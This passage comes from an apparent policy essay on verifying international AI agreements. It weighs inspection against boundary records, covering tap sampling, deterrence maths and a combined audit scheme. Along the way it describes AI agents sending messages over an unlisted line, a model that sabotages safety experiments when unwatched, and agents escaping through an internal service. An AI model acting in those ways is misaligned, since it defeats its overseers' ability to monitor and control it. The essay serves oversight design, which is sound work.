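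A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add electricity data, which governments can share more readily than most intelligence. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. These checks could expose a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, which uses about as much power as a small city. But if each of the 9,500 chips needs a little over a kilowatt, including cooling, the secret site would draw about 10 megawatts, which an ordinary factory can use.

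### Messages over an unlisted line

The developer's agents send data over the maintenance line from the earlier example. The gateway's log looks normal, and the carrier records the messages only if the line uses its equipment.

Examining the weights would show at most that the agents are willing to send such messages. Inspectors would learn more from the agents' transcripts, if they are complete and truthful, and still more from tracing the cables that leave the building. If inspectors don't find the line, the carrier doesn't operate it, and the transcripts omit the messages, the violation may come to light only when a recipient complains.

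### A hidden disposition that has not yet caused any action

Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to sabotage safety experiments when it judges that nobody is watching. Because it has not yet had the opportunity, its requests are the same as a harmless model's, and the boundary record contains no evidence of the tendency.

Inspection at least has a chance of finding the tendency, although current methods are weak. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. It finds no comparable method for detecting harmful AI outcomes before they appear, and says evidence from a model's internals isn't yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. The blue team's poor results in the first phase of the British auditing game support this assessment.

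A boundary can block the model's first harmful action even if nobody has detected the tendency, but only if the action breaks a rule that the boundary enforces. Limit B would stop a message to an unlisted address, but not the sabotage of an experiment inside the facility.

| Violation | Inspection | Boundary record | What both can miss | What the developer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run above limit A on declared chips | Finds it in genuine training logs, if inspectors can search for them | Shows long use of many chips; power data may contradict the declared purpose | Work hidden within the error of the capacity estimate | Inspection: logs, storage, staff. Boundary: job list, power data, samples to rerun |
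| The same run on undeclared chips | Finds nothing at declared sites; a visit to the right secret site would expose it | Contains nothing | A site that nobody suspects | Chip purchases and locations; a state may have to share electricity data |
| Messages over an unlisted line | Finds the line by tracing cables, or the messages in honest transcripts | The gateway's log contains nothing; a second writer's log may contain the messages | A line outside both the search and the second writer's network | Inspection: network plans, perhaps transcripts. Boundary: addresses and times |
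| Hidden disposition, no action yet | May find it, with many errors | Contains nothing | A disposition that appears only under conditions nobody tests | Deep access to the model, including permission to train it |

### Arguments for boundary records

A boundary record can let the developer keep its most valuable secrets private. The verifier of limit B needs addresses and times, whereas transcripts would also reveal customers' messages and the developer's working methods. A record is also continuous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections are labour-intensive and can't monitor a site all the time. Finally, the method doesn't depend on understanding the AI, so a gateway that compares addresses will work just as well on a future model that nobody can interpret.

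The best reply is that a developer with a bypass can submit an equally good record, because the record can't be used to show that every relevant action passed through the boundary.

The claim about secrets also needs a qualification for limit A, because a verifier can rerun declared work only if the developer stores training data and customers' prompts that it might otherwise delete. Someone could steal the stored prompts even if the verifier never reads them. Baker and colleagues note that storing this data would conflict with the "zero data retention" option some AI companies offer customers. They suggest keeping the data for perhaps a few days, or letting large customers keep their own logs.

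### Arguments for inspection

Inspection can reveal a danger before anyone acts on it, which matters most when the violation is irreversible. Daley writes that discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors inside the company might notice preparations for the run. If the danger is a hidden disposition in the model, the first time the model acts on it could be the disaster.

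Inspectors can also expose a false boundary, one that handles only part of the traffic. They can find it in an afternoon by opening the network cabinet, while a verifier who reads only the log might never discover it.

However, inspectors may misjudge what they find inside a model, as the British blue team did, and a dishonest inspector with access to the weights could steal them. These are strong objections to inspecting a model's dispositions but much weaker objections to inspecting the boundary. Inspectors can trace a cable without seeing any weights, and experts are unlikely to disagree about where it leads.

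### Inspecting the boundary

Inspectors need to check three things for limit B. First, they read the gateway's code, build the program themselves and confirm that its hash matches that of the program running on the gateway. Second, they trace the wiring to confirm that the agents' traffic reaches the gateway. Third, they look for other exits, such as backup lines, radio links, removable drives, and internal services that connect to the outside. OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal service of this kind. A useful test is to switch the gateway off for an hour and see whether any data still leaves the building.

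MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* examines the harder case of a facility whose owner is under suspicion. The verifier installs network taps and sends inspectors. The taps must intercept all, or almost all, communication with the AI chips, so the verifier must also deal with leaks through unintended channels. The paper assumes a "covert adversary", a cryptography term for a party that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Imperfect defences are enough against such a party if cheating would probably be discovered.

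The monitoring devices also need inspection, because either side could tamper with them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design. The developer would scan the devices for hidden parts and take apart a random sample. The verifier would seal the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and regularly examine a sample of the enclosures.

How much sampling helps depends on the limit. If the developer has rigged 10 of 500 taps, a verifier that examines 130 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one tap is rigged, the verifier must examine 475 for the same chance. One rigged tap would hide little of the work in a forbidden training run, but it could hide any number of messages to unlisted addresses. For limit B, it is therefore better to have a few exits and examine all of them.

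Boundary records still require inspection. The developer can keep its weights and training methods secret, but it has to open its network cabinets to inspectors. A map of every connection would help an attacker if it leaked, but the developer could then repair or rearrange its network, whereas it can't take back stolen weights.

### When cheating does not pay

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. In its simplest form, the condition is that the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which is mainly about companies that hold personal data, gives it as:

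k < ρ(F + L)

Here k is the gain from cheating, ρ is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and L is any further loss, such as customers who leave.

Suppose a forbidden run would bring the developer $500 million, and being caught would cost it $2 billion in total. Cheating loses money on average if the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. If the boundary and its records catch 80 per cent of violations, the expected cost of cheating is $1.6 billion, so the developer has good reason to comply.

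Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer has a route round the boundary, on which the verifier would catch only 10 per cent of violations. The verifier's overall estimate of the chance of detection falls to:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

The developer knows whether the route exists. If it does, the expected cost of cheating is only $200 million, and the developer gains by cheating. The verifier should therefore conclude that there is a 30 per cent chance that deterrence has failed completely, even though a 59 per cent overall chance of detection gives an expected cost of $1.18 billion, which seems enough to deter cheating. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter a developer with such a route, so it may be cheaper to send someone to look for the route.

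Repeated audits can raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80 per cent of the faults in them. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three. Repeated audits help detect a permanent bypass, but they help less with a training run that ends before the second audit.

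Raising the penalty deters violations less reliably than the formula implies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a result from game theory called the "paradox of penalties". When an inspector pays for each audit and chooses how many to carry out, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits, and the rate of violations stays the same. Later researchers have debated how far the result holds when the game is repeated or has more players. An agreement can avoid the problem by fixing the number of audits in advance.

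Between states, the penalty may simply be the end of the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused AI development. In the paper's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other catches it in time and resumes the race. A secret advance stops being attractive at the detection probability p where:

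3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p = 2.5

p ≈ 32 per cent

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind them. The example is still useful for distinguishing deterrence from assurance. At a 32 per cent chance of detection, cheating is no longer worthwhile, but a country that tried it anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that fears an irrational or desperate rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

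Detection also has to come in time for the other country to respond. As countries acquire more chips during the pause, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the leader. In Gan's example, it needs 12 months at the start but 5.7 months after two years. If the rate of monitoring stayed the same, the chance of detecting the project in time would drop from 32 to 17 per cent. More monitoring would restore the original chance, but after about 19 months the monitoring required would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months.

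Verification can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified agreement would make it harder for a side that cheats to build a large lead.

### A combined scheme

The methods can cover some of each other's weaknesses. For the running example, a scheme could work as follows:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on the exact claims to check. Inspectors then examine the boundary's code and wiring and search for other exits, and repeat this at random times and after every major change.
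2. The boundary logs everything it permits and blocks, and the verifier receives regular checkpoints of the log.
3. The verifier sends planted requests throughout the year, which gives it an upper bound on the failure rate of the routes it tests.
4. A carrier or another independent writer keeps its own record, and a program compares the two records every day.
5. Triggers agreed in advance, such as a mismatch between the records or a planted request that gets through, lead to a limited inspection.
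6. Inspectors examine each major new model before release, whether or not there has been a trigger.

Scheduled inspections of models are necessary because a hidden disposition that has caused no action won't set off any trigger.

Zhao and colleagues propose the independent record. They want official guidance to require a named second writer for every class of important action and to require regular comparison of the two records. To protect privacy, the second record would contain only the fields needed to decide whether the developer complied.

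A program should compare the agent's own record with the outside ledger, because readers do it badly. When Dai and colleagues gave AI examiners the ledger along with the record, the rate at which they correctly identified the fault changed by two percentage points or less in the main set of runs. With the record alone, the examiners also overestimated by 18 to 55 points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

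Automatic triggers will sometimes go off by mistake. If the scheme makes 100 comparisons a day and one in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the verifier will get three or four a year. The developer would reasonably object if each one led straight to a search of its training records.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a series of steps that become more intrusive only if doubts remain. Suppose the carrier's log contains a message that the gateway's log lacks. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, and the developer might show that a contractor's laptop had sent the message. If the explanation failed, the verifier would take more samples and interview more people at the site. Next, it could let its compliance tests release more than a pass or fail, and then allow people to examine the records, starting with the developer's own staff. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer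 switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation, or impose a partial penalty.

A refusal of access is also more informative when the parties have agreed on what triggers an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make non-cooperation itself a breach, and that nuclear inspectors may treat non-cooperation as a sign of a more serious violation. A developer that had accepted limited inspections in advance would find it harder to justify refusing one.

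Daley proposes a similar arrangement for the United States and China. A jointly run technical body would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and request controlled access if the evidence suggested a violation. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. Consequences would become more severe in steps, from closer inspection to loss of access to the other country's market.

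Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of companies combine automatic monitoring of anything that changes quickly, periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

### Proposals and current practice

All of these schemes are still proposals. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, but they describe a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict. A verdict of "undecidable" would count as correct where the remaining evidence was not enough to settle the question.

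Physical inspection is the closest to being ready, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable now. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the other methods they examined needed years of research, but that more physical access could often make up for missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One plan for doing this would require specialised monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Fist and colleagues want the American government to speed up work on verification technology for parties that don't trust each other.

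Some parts have been tested in small trials. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot that used hardware security features to keep safety tests confidential, although Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions of these features. Brundage and colleagues put the best company audits in January 2026 at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have more access than that level requires, but their published terms don't provide for an independent record of the companies' computing or a right to inspect when such a record shows a discrepancy.
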